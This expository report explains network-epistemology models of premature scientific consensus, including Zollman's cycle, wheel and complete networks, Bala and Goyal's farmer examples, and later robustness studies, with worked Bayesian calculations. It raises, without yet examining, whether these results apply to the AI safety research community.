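# Premature consensus in research communities: what network models of science show, and whether they apply to AI safety

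## Background: theory choice as a problem for a community

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication among people affects what they come to believe. Much of the work uses computer simulations in which scientists test rival theories and share their results with some or all of their colleagues. The best-known finding is that a community in which everyone shares everything can give up the better theory too early. If that holds outside the simulations, it matters for small fields whose members all read one another's work. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, may be such a field.

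The finding bears on an older puzzle about why anyone would keep testing a theory that looks worse than its rival. If all the researchers in a field saw the same evidence and reasoned from it in the same way, they would all favour the same theory, and presumably they would all work on it. Sometimes that is the right outcome, since most theories that lose out really are worse. But early evidence is thin, and a theory can look worse because of a few unlucky experiments, or because nobody has yet spent the years needed to develop it.

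### Kuhn, Kitcher and Strevens

One answer is that scientists do not all reason in quite the same way. In his 1970s essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn listed five standards for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that people who accept all five can still disagree, because the standards are imprecise and often conflict. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, better explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more. Kuhn thought such disagreement was useful, because if every scientist applied the same formula, they would all switch theories at the same moment, and nobody would have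 tried out the new one beforehand.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked what happens if scientists do reason alike. He imagined that on the morning of April 23, 1787, the evidence stood at 0.51 for phlogiston and 0.49 for Lavoisier's new chemistry, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. Perfectly rational chemists would all have backed phlogiston in the morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory once the news spread. Kitcher judged this a badly run community because, with the evidence so close, it would do better to keep some people on each theory.

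His remedy relied on scientists' ambition. Suppose chemists have two methods for working out the structure of a molecule, only one of which can succeed, and that *n* chemists using a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's intrinsic promise and *k* measures how quickly it responds to effort, so each extra chemist adds less than the one before. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 chemists, the methods have promises of 0.5 and 0.3, and *k* = 0.1. If everyone picks the more promising method, the community's chance of success is 0.50. If 53 chemists use the first method and 47 the second, it is 0.79. Now suppose there is a prize, which everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning. When the first method is crowded, a chemist has a better chance of winning by switching to the second, so some switch, and the numbers settle near 63 and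 37. The community's chance of success is again about 0.79, even if each chemist cares only about winning the prize.

Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) extended the idea to the credit that science already gives to whoever makes a discovery first, at the expense of everyone else who was close. Strevens explained this rule as a way to spread effort efficiently among research programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* credits the philosopher Kevin Zollman with a fair objection to both accounts. Kitcher and Strevens assume that a truth-seeker wants to find the truth personally, but someone who is happy for anyone to find it needs no prize to take up the neglected method.

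A more important limitation for this report is that a community in Kitcher's models can fail to find the answer but cannot agree on a false one. In his molecule example, scientists can tell whether an answer is right once they find it, and in his treatment of rival theories, he assumed that a theory that overcomes all its problems is correct. Network models drop these assumptions and allow results to be misleading.

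### The parts of a network model

The usual tool is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple decision-makers follow stated rules and the modeller observes what the group does. For example, a model might have ten doctors, each of whom prescribes whichever of two drugs she thinks is better, counts the recoveries and shares the count with certain colleagues. The rules don't require the doctors to agree. The modeller runs the simulation thousands of times to see how often they do, and on which drug. Social scientists have built such models since the 1970s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) recounts, and philosophers of science adopted them in the 2000s.

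The doctors face a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice between options with unknown success rates, where one learns about an option only when someone tries it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Suppose a gambler has won on six of ten pulls of the left machine and one of three pulls of the right. She can stay with the left, which exploits what she knows, or return to the right, which explores. Three pulls are too few to judge the right machine well, but if it really is worse, every further pull costs her money. In science, a machine corresponds to a theory or method, a pull to a study, and a win to a successful application. Most of these models have two options, while landscape models, a separate family, have hundreds.

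Simulated scientists are usually myopic, in that they always pursue the theory that now looks best and give no weight to what they could learn from the other. This simplification assumes that scientists work on the theory they believe. Kitcher doubted that real scientists would believe one theory and work on another, because a person who wants true beliefs for herself has every reason to pursue the theory more likely to be true. Incentives also favor that theory. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a recent survey of the field, Zollman describes exploration as a public good: the explorer makes the sacrifice and the whole group benefits, so individuals left to themselves may explore too little.

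For a theory to "look best", the simulated scientist needs a number. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1; someone who is 90% sure that it is raining has a credence of 0.9. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising credences in the light of evidence. Turn the credence into odds by dividing it by one minus itself, then multiply the odds by the ratio

P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false).

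Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.66 that a new treatment beats the old one, which makes her odds about 1.94. Her trial gives a disappointing result, which had probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Her odds fall by a third, to 1.29, and her credence falls to 0.564. Because that is still above one half, she tries the new treatment again. A second such result would lower her credence to 0.463, and she would go back to the old treatment.

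The last ingredient is the network. Each researcher is a node, drawn as a dot, and a link between two nodes means that those two see each other's results. In Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the 2007 paper that brought these models into philosophy, only results pass along the links. A simulated scientist hears no opinions, and she draws no inference from a neighbour's choice of project about what that neighbour may have heard elsewhere. Density is the share of all possible links that exist. Ten researchers make 45 possible pairs, and three standard shapes use them very differently:

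| Network | Who sees whose results | Links among ten researchers | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Each sees exactly two neighbours, in a ring | 10 | 0.22 |
| Wheel | Nine form a ring; the tenth, at the hub, shares results with all of them | 18 | 0.40 |
| Complete | Everyone sees everyone | 45 | 1.00 |

The density of a cycle of *n* researchers is 2/(*n* − 1), so it falls as the group grows. Each person always has two neighbours, but the density is 0.4 for six people and 0.02 for a hundred. This makes it hard to compare densities between groups of different sizes.

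### Evidence that arrives only while someone works on it

Everything later in this report depends on the assumption that researchers try only the option they think is best. Zollman gives a small example. Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one, whose success rate is already known. The new treatment is in fact better. C and D think it is better and test it, while A and B stay with the old one. Both tests give the disappointing result described above. When the four pool their results and update, their credences drop to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody tests the new treatment, so no new evidence can raise their credences, and the community permanently abandons the better treatment. This takes only modest bad luck, since each disappointing result had probability 0.4 and the two together had probability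 0.16.

If D had not heard about C's result, her credence would have been 0.564 (the paper prints 0.5621, an error that does not affect the outcome), and she would have run a second trial. If the four are arranged in a cycle with C and D on opposite sides, C and D hear only from A and B, who have no results on the new treatment, so D keeps testing it. But if C and D are neighbours, each sees both bad results, all four credences end below one half, and the community abandons the new treatment, as it did when everybody met. A sparse network can therefore stop unlucky results from spreading, but it does not always do so. In Zollman's simulations, sparser communities did better on average.

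Two conditions produce the trap: researchers get evidence about a treatment only by working on it, and work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. Zollman notes that relaxing either condition would reopen the question, because researchers who had given up on the new treatment could then still learn about it. The trap affects only researchers who underrate the new treatment, because they stop testing it and so get no results that could correct them. Those who overrate it keep testing, and the results gradually lower their opinion of it.

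In many settings, evidence arrives whatever people believe. Zollman's survey gives the example of friends who argue about the prospects of an American football team and get news about the players all week, whichever way they lean. If the four medical researchers had received a monthly bulletin of trials run elsewhere, the new results would soon have outweighed two unlucky ones. Groups that only receive information can still go wrong. When people announce in turn whether they think a bag holds more red or more blue marbles, later speakers may follow earlier ones and ignore what they drew themselves. Good evidence then exists but never reaches the group, whereas in the medical example the missing evidence was never produced.

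Some fields fit the assumption better than others. A farmer deciding whether to switch to a new seed fits it well, since somebody has to plant the seed to learn its yield. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, whose 1998 model Zollman adapted, had such farmers in mind. The fit is poorer where studies compare both theories at once, or where work on the favoured theory also produces evidence about its rival. Anyone who wants to apply the results to a particular science has to establish how well it fits the assumption before asking how densely its members communicate.

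### Ending a disagreement too early, and judging the outcome

The four researchers reached a premature consensus, meaning that they agreed on an inferior theory before the better one had been tested enough. They lacked transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough to test the rival theories and then ends in agreement. The disagreement has to end because a community that keeps dividing its effort keeps putting some of it into the worse theory. In medicine, this means that some patients keep receiving the worse treatment.

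Kitcher gives two historical cases that show how hard it is to tell, while a disagreement is going on, whether it has lasted long enough. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no available force could move the continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, which later won. By the 1790s, only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still hoped to revive the phlogiston theory, and they failed. Colleagues at the time would have had trouble telling which of the two men was wasting his effort. Kitcher was glad that both minorities persisted, even if it was unreasonable for Priestley himself to do so.

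Modellers score a simulated community on measures that include reliability and speed, and a network that does well on one may do badly on another. Reliability is the share of runs in which the whole community reaches the better theory. Speed is the number of rounds it takes to get there. Zollman averaged speed over the successful runs only, so settling quickly on the worse theory doesn't improve a network's score. He declined to rank the two measures because he thought the right balance depends on the circumstances. A slow, reliable community is preferable when a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay.

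The last measure is whether the community reaches agreement at all. This hardly mattered in the 2007 model, because every run ended either with everyone on the old treatment or with every credence in the new one above 0.9999. In other models, some runs end in polarization, a lasting disagreement in which groups settle on different theories and stop influencing each other. Other runs reach the modeller's time limit with the question still open. A table of success rates may count both as failures, although a few more rounds might settle the open runs but not the polarized ones. Agreement also doesn't show that a community is right, so Zollman (2012) examined the two separately in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*. He found that more contact between people could help a group both to agree and to be right, but did not always do so.

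## How a well-connected community can abandon the better theory

Economists worked out how a group can agree on the wrong option before philosophers asked the question about scientists. In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), Bala and Goyal proved results about learning in networks that explain much of what Zollman's simulations later found.

### Five people whom everyone watches

The working-paper version, Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), gives the simplest case. In farming terms, an old crop succeeds half the time. A new crop succeeds with probability π if it is good and 1 − π if it is bad, where π is more than one half, and nobody knows which it is. Each farmer plants the crop she thinks better, looks at her own harvest and her neighbours', and updates her credence by Bayes' rule. Like Zollman's scientists, she draws no conclusions from a neighbour's choice of crop. A fully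 rational farmer would also work out what her neighbours knew and whether to leave the risky planting to them. Bala and Goyal deliberately left out these calculations because they would have made the effect of the network very hard to isolate.

They first proved that everyone does equally well in the long run, as long as a chain of neighbours connects every two people. A farmer who keeps watching her neighbour's harvests cannot earn less than he does forever, because she would see that his crop was better and switch. The same is true of him and his other neighbours, and so on along the chain. So if the two crops differ in value, everyone ends up planting the same one, but it may be the worse one.

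Lasting disagreement therefore requires crops of equal value. Bala and Goyal simulated two groups of ten farmers, with each group initially favouring a different but equally good crop. Within each group, everyone saw everyone else's harvests. As more members of one group could also see the other group's harvests, both crops stayed in use less often. When all twenty farmers could see one another's harvests, they always abandoned one of the crops.

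Any finite society can abandon the better crop. Enough failed harvests would discourage even the most hopeful farmer, and there is always some chance that everybody has that many failures in a row. Bala and Goyal showed that an infinite society can abandon it too. In their example, infinitely many farmers live along a line, and each sees the harvests of the neighbours on either side. Everyone also sees the harvests of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. The new crop is good, and all the farmers begin slightly in favour of it, so they all plant it.

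Suppose that π is 0.6. With probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, all five royal harvests fail. Every farmer then sees at least five failures and at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours'. Even a surplus of two failures divides her odds that the new crop is better by (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, which is enough to lower any credence of 0.69 or less to below one half. In the second season everyone goes back to the old crop for good, even though about 60% of the infinitely many new-crop harvests had succeeded.

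Without the five royals, this society finds the better crop with certainty. The proof relies on farmers who see entirely different harvests. Bala and Goyal call two farmers locally independent if nobody belongs to both of their neighbourhoods, where each farmer counts as part of her own. Suppose that *m* farmers are locally independent of one another, have no more than some fixed number of neighbours, and start out hopeful enough about the new crop. Each of them has at least some chance λ of never meeting a run of failures bad enough to put her off. Because they see different harvests, the probability that all of them give up is at most

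(1 − λ)^*m*.

If λ is 0.1, this is 0.35 for ten such farmers and 0.005 for fifty, and it shrinks towards zero as the number grows. A single farmer who perseveres is enough, because her neighbours, and then their neighbours, will see that her crop does better. But with a Royal Family, no two farmers are locally independent, so extra farmers add no protection of this kind.

A society with a Royal Family still learns if it includes people whose beliefs about the new crop come arbitrarily close to certainty (a later section deals with strong beliefs), or if a single harvest can provide overwhelming evidence. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) adapted the example to people who act strategically, and showed that they too can fail to learn if there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be. *Learning in Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which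 a Royal Family network was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than the other two networks tested. The subjects exchanged guesses but gathered no new evidence, so the experiment bears on the danger of very prominent people and not on the loss of evidence when everyone stops testing.

### One unlucky round in numbers

Zollman's 2007 model applies the same idea to groups of three to ten researchers. The old option has a known success rate of 0.5. The new option's rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. In the simulations, ε is 0.001 and the new option is the better one. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), each researcher starts with a random credence that the new option is better. In each round she runs 1,000 trials of the option she favours, and then she and her neighbours update their credences using one another's success counts.

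Suppose she sees *k* successes in *n* trials of the new option. Each success multiplies her odds by (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε), and each failure divides them by the same number. The logarithm of her odds therefore moves by

(2*k* − *n*) · ln((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)).

With ε = 0.001, the logarithm in this formula is 0.004. A batch of 1,000 trials produces 501 successes on average, so the average shift is 2 × 0.004, or 0.008, in the right direction. But the number of successes has a standard deviation of about 15.8, which gives the shift a standard deviation of about 0.126. That is almost sixteen times the average shift, so a single batch is nearly all noise.

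Now take a researcher with a credence of 0.6. Her log-odds are ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and she will drop the new option if one round moves her further than that in the wrong direction. Assume that everyone whose results she sees, herself included, is testing the new option. The average shift grows in proportion to the number of batches, and the standard deviation grows with its square root. A normal approximation then gives these chances:

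| Batches she sees in the first round | Average shift | Standard deviation | Chance that she drops below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (working alone) | 0.008 | 0.126 | 0.05% |
| 3 (in a cycle) | 0.024 | 0.219 | 2.5% |
| 10 (in a complete network of ten) | 0.080 | 0.400 | 11.2% |

The assumption makes the chances in the lower two rows too high for a typical run. If the starting credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about half the group will favour the new option at first. In a cycle, our researcher would then see about two batches and have about a 1% chance of giving up in the first round. In a complete network, she would see five or six batches and have about a 6 or 7% chance.

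More data makes the researcher more likely to choose wrongly because she starts out favoring the better theory, with a credence only a little above one half. A small amount of data barely changes her credence, while a large amount can change it a lot, usually upward but sometimes down past one half.

### Why the group does not recover

If she stops testing the new option while some of her colleagues continue, little harm is done, because she may still see their results and can switch back if the results are good. The error becomes permanent when the last person testing the new option stops, as happened with the four medical researchers.

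In a complete network, each round multiplies everyone's odds that the new option is better by the same number, so the members' ranking from most to least optimistic never changes. The community therefore abandons the new option when its most optimistic member's credence falls below one half.

Bayes' rule lets us estimate the chance that the most confident scientist gives up on a new option that really is better. If her initial credence in it is *c*, her odds against it start at (1 − *c*)/*c*. These odds stay the same on average from one round to the next, because rare large rises balance frequent falls. But they must end up either near 0, when she has become sure of the truth, or at 1 or slightly more, when she gives up. For the average to stay the same, the probability that she gives up must be about (1 − *c*)/*c*, which is 0.11 for a credence of 0.9 and 0.67 for a credence of 0.6. For the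 highest of ten credences spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, this probability averages one ninth. A complete network of ten should therefore find the better option in about 89% of runs, and simulations give the same figure.

In the same simulations, a cycle of ten succeeds in about 97% of runs, so the failure rate falls from about 11% to 3%. Rosenstock and colleagues call the difference between the two networks' success rates, here about eight percentage points, the Zollman effect.

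A cycle abandons the new option less often than a complete network because its members see different results, not because each of them is much harder to discourage. The probability that the most optimistic researcher ever gives up is roughly (1 − *c*)/*c* whether she sees three batches a round or ten, though with fewer batches she takes longer to give up. No network can abandon the new option unless she gives up at some point, so none can fail much more often than the complete network does. In a complete network, everyone sees the same results, so the research ends when she gives up. In a cycle, someone on the far side of the ring may by then be more optimistic than she is and keep testing, and the results can gradually win the others back. This is Bala and Goyal's local independence on a small scale, since a ring of ten has room for three researchers with entirely separate neighbourhoods,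 while a complete network has room for only one.

Zollman compared the cycle, the wheel and the complete network for groups of three to ten researchers. The cycle was the most reliable and the complete network the least, with the wheel in between. The order for speed was the reverse. The wheel probably falls in the middle because bad luck at its hub reaches everybody at once, while the researchers on the rim still have some results of their own. To see whether the pattern held beyond these three shapes, Zollman also simulated every possible network of six researchers. On average, networks with more links settled faster and were right less often. The next section explains how the size of this difference, and whether it is visible at all, depends on the parameters.

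### When both options are uncertain

In the 2007 model, everyone knows how good the old option is. Zollman dropped that assumption in a 2010 model, which he used to discuss research on peptic ulcers (covered in a later section). In the 2010 model, researchers are unsure about both options and can consider any success rate between 0 and 1 for each.

She represents her opinion of each option by a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Her best estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After *s* successes in *n* trials, the two numbers become

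α + *s* and β + *n* − *s*.

In effect, α counts successes and β counts failures, including some imaginary ones from before the research began. Zollman drew the starting values at random between 0 and 4, so an initial opinion carries the weight of at most eight trials. Each round has 1,000 trials, so a single round leaves the initial opinion with almost no influence. For example, someone who starts with α = 1 and β = 3 expects a success rate of 0.25. If she then sees 500 successes in 1,000 trials, her estimate rises to 501/1,004, or 0.499.

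In these models, a researcher revises her opinion of a method only when she or a neighbour tries it. Zollman gives the example of a lone researcher who expects one method to succeed at a rate of 0.25 and another at 0.75. The true rates are 0.8 and 0.75. She picks the second method, gets about the results she expected, and has no reason to try the first, which is better.

Zollman's group simulations set the true success rates at 0.5 and 0.499 and ran for 10,000 rounds. A run counted as a success only if every researcher ended on the better option. The first results are almost useless for identifying the better option, since the success rate in a batch of 1,000 trials has a standard deviation of about 0.016, sixteen times the true difference. If the group tests each option in a single batch, the worse one comes out ahead about 48% of the time. In a complete network, everyone then has nearly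 the same estimates and moves to whichever option is ahead.

Once researchers abandon an option, their estimate of it stays fixed while nobody is using it. Suppose they abandoned the better option because the worse one was ahead through luck. As results accumulate, their estimate of the worse option falls back towards 0.499. If their estimate of the better option was 0.503 when they abandoned it, they will eventually return to it. If an unlucky batch had left that estimate at 0.490, they probably never will. The error is therefore less final than in the 2007 model, because a bad enough run with the option they are using can still send researchers back to the other one.

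The cycle again did best, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman also searched all networks of up to six researchers, and the denser ones did worse on average. He warned readers not to take the size of the differences too seriously, since it changes with the gap between the two success rates. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) describes limiting communication as one of several ways to avoid settling too early.

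### Individual and group rationality

By ordinary standards, nobody in the complete network does anything wrong. Each researcher updates correctly on all the available evidence. An extra batch of honest data also improves her next choice on average, so she has good reason to want it. A member of a ten-person cycle never sees seven of her colleagues' results, which looks like poor practice, yet her community is right more often. In his survey, Zollman makes a similar point about people who announce their guesses in turn. Bubbles and groupthink can arise among perfectly rational people, so one should not assume that biased individuals are to blame.

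*The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, examines how far this separation goes. Their thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. To make this precise, they call a method successful if the probability of choosing a best option approaches one as research continues, whatever the world is like. This standard applies to what researchers do rather than what they believe. Someone who tested every theory in rotation forever would learn which was best but still fail the standard, because she would keep working on the others just as often, like an astronomer who regularly went back to developing models with the Earth at the centre.

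By this standard, the rule that Zollman's simulated scientists follow is defective, because even a lone researcher who always tests the theory with the best record so far can drop the better theory after poor early results and never come back to it. His simulations therefore show that a method with a known weakness fails more often when everyone shares the same evidence, not that faultless individual methods add up to a bad community. Supporting the first half of the thesis would require an example of a method that works for one researcher but fails when several use it.

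Mayo-Wilson and colleagues construct a rule for choosing theories that works for a lone researcher but can fail in a group. At stage *n*, a researcher usually tests the theory with the best record, but with probability 1/*n*^*k* she tries something else, where *k* is the number of people whose results she sees, including herself. If she works alone, *k* is 1 and the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so she tries every theory infinitely often and learns how good each one is. Her experiments with other theories become rarer over time, so she settles on the best theory. With one colleague, *k* is 2 and the sum, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is only about 1.64. After a bad start, there is a real chance that neither of them ever tries the better theory again.

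Exploring less because one has colleagues may seem odd, but Mayo-Wilson et al. answer that the same formula describes a researcher who explores less as she sees more evidence, which isn't unreasonable in itself. But both researchers treat the shared evidence as a reason to stop exploring, and neither makes up for the exploration the other has given up.

For the other half of the thesis, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues imagine researchers who each have a pet theory. At stage *n*, such a researcher tests her pet theory with probability 1/*n* and otherwise tests whichever theory has the best record. Alone, she would stay with her pet theory forever, even if it were bad, because she starts with it and never gets a result for any other theory. But in a connected group with at least one supporter of every theory, the best theory's supporter keeps testing it, her neighbours see how well it does and take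 it up, and their neighbours follow. Everyone finds a best theory, although none of them would be sure to do so alone. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues think much of cognitive psychology arguably works this way, since researchers there defend rival accounts of human concepts but can change their minds when the evidence is strong.

Only one of the two halves holds under a stricter standard, which requires a method to succeed whatever methods a researcher's colleagues use. Some methods that work in isolation fail this test. For instance, a researcher might choose each option in proportion to the total payoff she has seen from it. If enough of her colleagues stubbornly repeat an inferior option, their combined payoffs will keep drawing her towards it. But if every member's method meets the stricter standard, the group succeeds as well, so individuals who are rational in this strong sense cannot form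 an irrational group. Group success still doesn't guarantee individual success, because the researchers with pet theories succeed together inside any larger network even though each would be unreliable alone.

A researcher with any number of colleagues would meet the stricter standard if her exploration rate fell only as 1/*n*, because she would still test every theory infinitely often. She is protected because other people's results never entirely replace her own exploration. But all these theorems describe what happens if research goes on for ever, so a field whose methods meet every standard could still spend a century on the wrong theory.

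## When fewer links help and when they only cause delay

Zollman's figures come from a very hard problem, in which the two options differ by one success in a thousand trials. He thought other parameter values would change the size of the cycle's advantage but not the ranking of the networks. In a footnote to the 2007 paper, which Rosenstock and colleagues quote, he wrote that the relationship between the cycle, the wheel and the complete network "remains the same" for "any setting of the parameters". In the abstract, he called the tradeoff between reliability and speed "robust".

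Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by running the 2007 model over a much wider range of settings. They compared only the cycle and the complete network, since any effect of sparseness should appear between those two. They raised the better option's success rate from 0.501 to as much as 0.7, varied the number of trials per round from one to several thousand, and simulated communities of 4 to 100 researchers. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. A smaller set of runs with the 2010 model gave similar results.

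### The problem has to be hard

With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage disappears quickly as the better option improves. The table compares the gap between the networks with a normal approximation of how often the data are misleading. In a complete network of ten, each member sees five batches in the first round if half the group is testing the new option.

| Success rate of the new option (the old one has 0.5) | Chance that one batch points the wrong way | Chance that five pooled batches do | Cycle's advantage in reliability |
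|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 47% | 44% | about 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 26% | 8% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 6% | 0.02% | none |

At 0.525 the complete network almost never goes wrong, so the cycle has no errors to prevent. It still takes longer to reach agreement.

Smaller batches have the opposite effect. Rosenstock and colleagues held the success rate at 0.51 and varied the number of trials per round, and the cycle's advantage grew as the batches shrank. Researchers need about the same total number of trials to settle the question no matter how they divide the trials into rounds. With small batches, they reconsider more often, each time based on a short run of data that is more likely to mislead.

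These two results have the same explanation. When ε is small, the formula for log-odds in the previous section implies that a batch of *n* trials moves a researcher's log-odds by about 8*n*ε² on average, with a standard deviation of about 4ε√*n*. Both quantities depend only on *n*ε². Ten trials at a success rate of 0.51 are therefore as informative as 1,000 trials at 0.501, and a cycle of ten researchers should have roughly the same eight-point advantage in both cases. With a single trial per round, the problem would be just as hard at a success rate of about 0.53.

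A problem can be hard because the options barely differ or because data arrive a few at a time, as they might for doctors who each see one suitable patient between meetings. In the first case, the community may well choose the wrong option, but it loses only one success in a thousand. Premature consensus is more worrying in the second case, because the community can miss a difference of several percentage points.

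Rosenstock and colleagues also tested more directly whether the Zollman effect is linked to difficulty, using the average time networks took to agree as a rough measure of how hard each setting was. The effect was larger where agreement took longer, both among communities of up to 20 and among those of 50 or more.

These results are consistent with Zollman's ranking. In this model, Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the cycle, and they allow that the cycle may keep a tiny advantage where they found none. Even with 10,000 runs per setting, chance variation would hide a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point. But the new runs do undermine the idea of a general tradeoff between speed and reliability, because the cycle is slower throughout, yet across most of the range it is not measurably more reliable.

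It is less clear how much this should reassure real scientists. Rosenstock and colleagues describe the settings with a notable effect as a small niche, but the size of the niche depends on which settings one chooses to simulate. Even a small research community can tell a success rate of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with 1,000 trials per round, so including such easy cases makes the niche look smaller. The simulations don't show how many real disputes are hard enough for the effect to appear. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called decreased connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract drops the phrase, and the article says only that the results should lower our confidence to some degree, which fits the evidence better.

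Showing people less data is also an odd response to a shortage of it. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or rely on members who are stubborn or willing to explore. A later section compares such remedies, including those in the work of Jonard and colleagues.

### Being small and being densely connected

Rosenstock and colleagues also varied the size of the community, testing up to 100 researchers on Zollman's hard problem, with a success rate of 0.501 and 1,000 trials per round. With 100 researchers, those in the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs, and those in the cycle found it in 100%. Researchers took an average of 20 rounds to agree in the complete network and 1,977 in the cycle, because good results had to spread from neighbour to neighbour around the ring.

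| Researchers | Complete network ends on the worse option | Cycle ends on the worse option | Gain from using the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 11% of runs | about 3% | about 8 points |
| 100 | 0.88% | none, or almost none | about 0.9 points |

The table separates the risk of being small from the risk of being dense, which people often confuse. A complete network of ten researchers fails about ten percentage points more often than a complete network of 100. Both have a density of 1, so this difference comes from size. The extra risk from density is the gap within each row between the complete network and the cycle, which is eight points for ten researchers and less than one for 100. Adding 90 researchers to a complete network of ten and linking everyone therefore improves its reliability slightly more than cutting 35 of its 45 links to leave a cycle.

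With these settings, the cycle's advantage over the complete network grows until the community has about ten members and then shrinks. A cycle of three is a complete network, so it has no advantage, and a cycle of four lacks only two of the six possible links. Zollman's largest groups were therefore close to the size at which sparseness helps most.

The ring's gain of about one percentage point in reliability is worth the delay only if the decision will stand for a very long time. Suppose that, on average, a quarter of the ring's 100 researchers use the worse option during the 1,977 rounds. The community then loses as much as if everyone had used it for about 490 rounds. The complete network has a 0.88% chance of settling on the worse option, so its expected loss is that large only if the option stays in use for about 56,000 rounds.

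A larger cycle does better because it has room for more separate neighbourhoods. Rosenstock and colleagues explain the reliability of large communities by the amount of information their members receive, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a member of a cycle sees at most three batches per round whatever the cycle's size.

In the complete network, too, extra data play a smaller part than one might expect. However much each round brings, the chance that the community gives up the better option is still at most (1 − *c*)/*c*, where *c* is its most optimistic member's credence. For *N* starting credences spread evenly between 0 and 1, this limit averages about

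1/(*N* − 1),

which is 1% for 100 researchers, close to the simulated 0.88%. Most of the large community's safety therefore comes from the fact that one of its 100 randomly chosen members is likely to start out about 99% sure of the better option.

Real researchers may not differ so widely at the start, particularly if they trained together or entered the field for the same reasons. Size protects a densely connected community much less if its members start out thinking alike. Suppose all 100 begin with a credence of 0.7. Their pooled results in the first round shift everyone's log-odds by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.26. A fall of 0.85 would end the research, and the chance of that in the first round alone is about 10%. A ring of 100 people with the same credence would almost never abandon the research, because it contains 33 separate neighbourhoods, each with a better than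 even chance of continuing.

Work on bandit problems outside philosophy also finds that sharing all results doesn't remove the danger of premature consensus. In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), each decision-maker sees all earlier results and picks the option that looks best. The paper proves that nearly everyone may end up choosing the worse option. When the two options are close enough, the guaranteed minimum chance of this failure falls only with the square root of the number of initial samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews later results and reports that people who never explore typically have some chance of failure. These proofs concern myopic choice under full information and don't compare sparse networks with dense ones, so they don't support cutting links as a solution.

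### Theories that change and scientists who hesitate

All the simulations so far give each theory a fixed success rate. Real theories can look equally good at first and turn out very different after decades of work. Antibiotics now cure about 90% of peptic ulcers and antacids fewer than 30%, although the theories behind the two treatments once seemed about equally promising.

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) rebuilt Zollman's 2010 model to allow for this. The details are in their companion paper, *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. The better theory begins with a success rate of 0.5 and the worse with 0.499. Every 100 rounds, the better theory's rate moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 1, and the worse theory's moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards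 0. After 1,000 rounds, the gap has grown from 0.1 to about 1.1 percentage points.

A community in this model can abandon the better theory, but it always returns to it, because the worse theory fails more and more often. Frey and Šešelja therefore measured how long a community took to settle on the better theory, instead of how often it did so. By this measure the cycle still beat the complete network when they changed nothing else. Zollman's 2007 speed figures favoured the complete network, but they left out the failed runs. Frey and Šešelja's measure includes the long periods a community spends on the worse theory.

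Frey and Šešelja then tried three further changes, separately and together:

- **Critical exchange.** When a scientist hears that the rival theory has done better than she expected, the criticism prompts her to improve her own work. The success rate of her theory moves a little further towards 1 if the theory is the better one, and towards 0 if it is the worse one.
- **Reluctance to switch.** A scientist changes theories only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds.
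- **A margin.** A scientist treats the theories as equally good unless the rival's estimated success rate is higher by at least 0.1.

Frey and Šešelja ran each combination 10,000 times, with 4 to 11 scientists and up to 100,000 rounds. Reluctance to switch was enough to remove the cycle's lead over the complete network, and so was the margin. In some of these cases the complete network became faster. Critical exchange did not remove the lead. The results stayed the same when the success rates changed every 10 or 500 rounds. They concluded that the effect of connectedness is "highly context-dependent".

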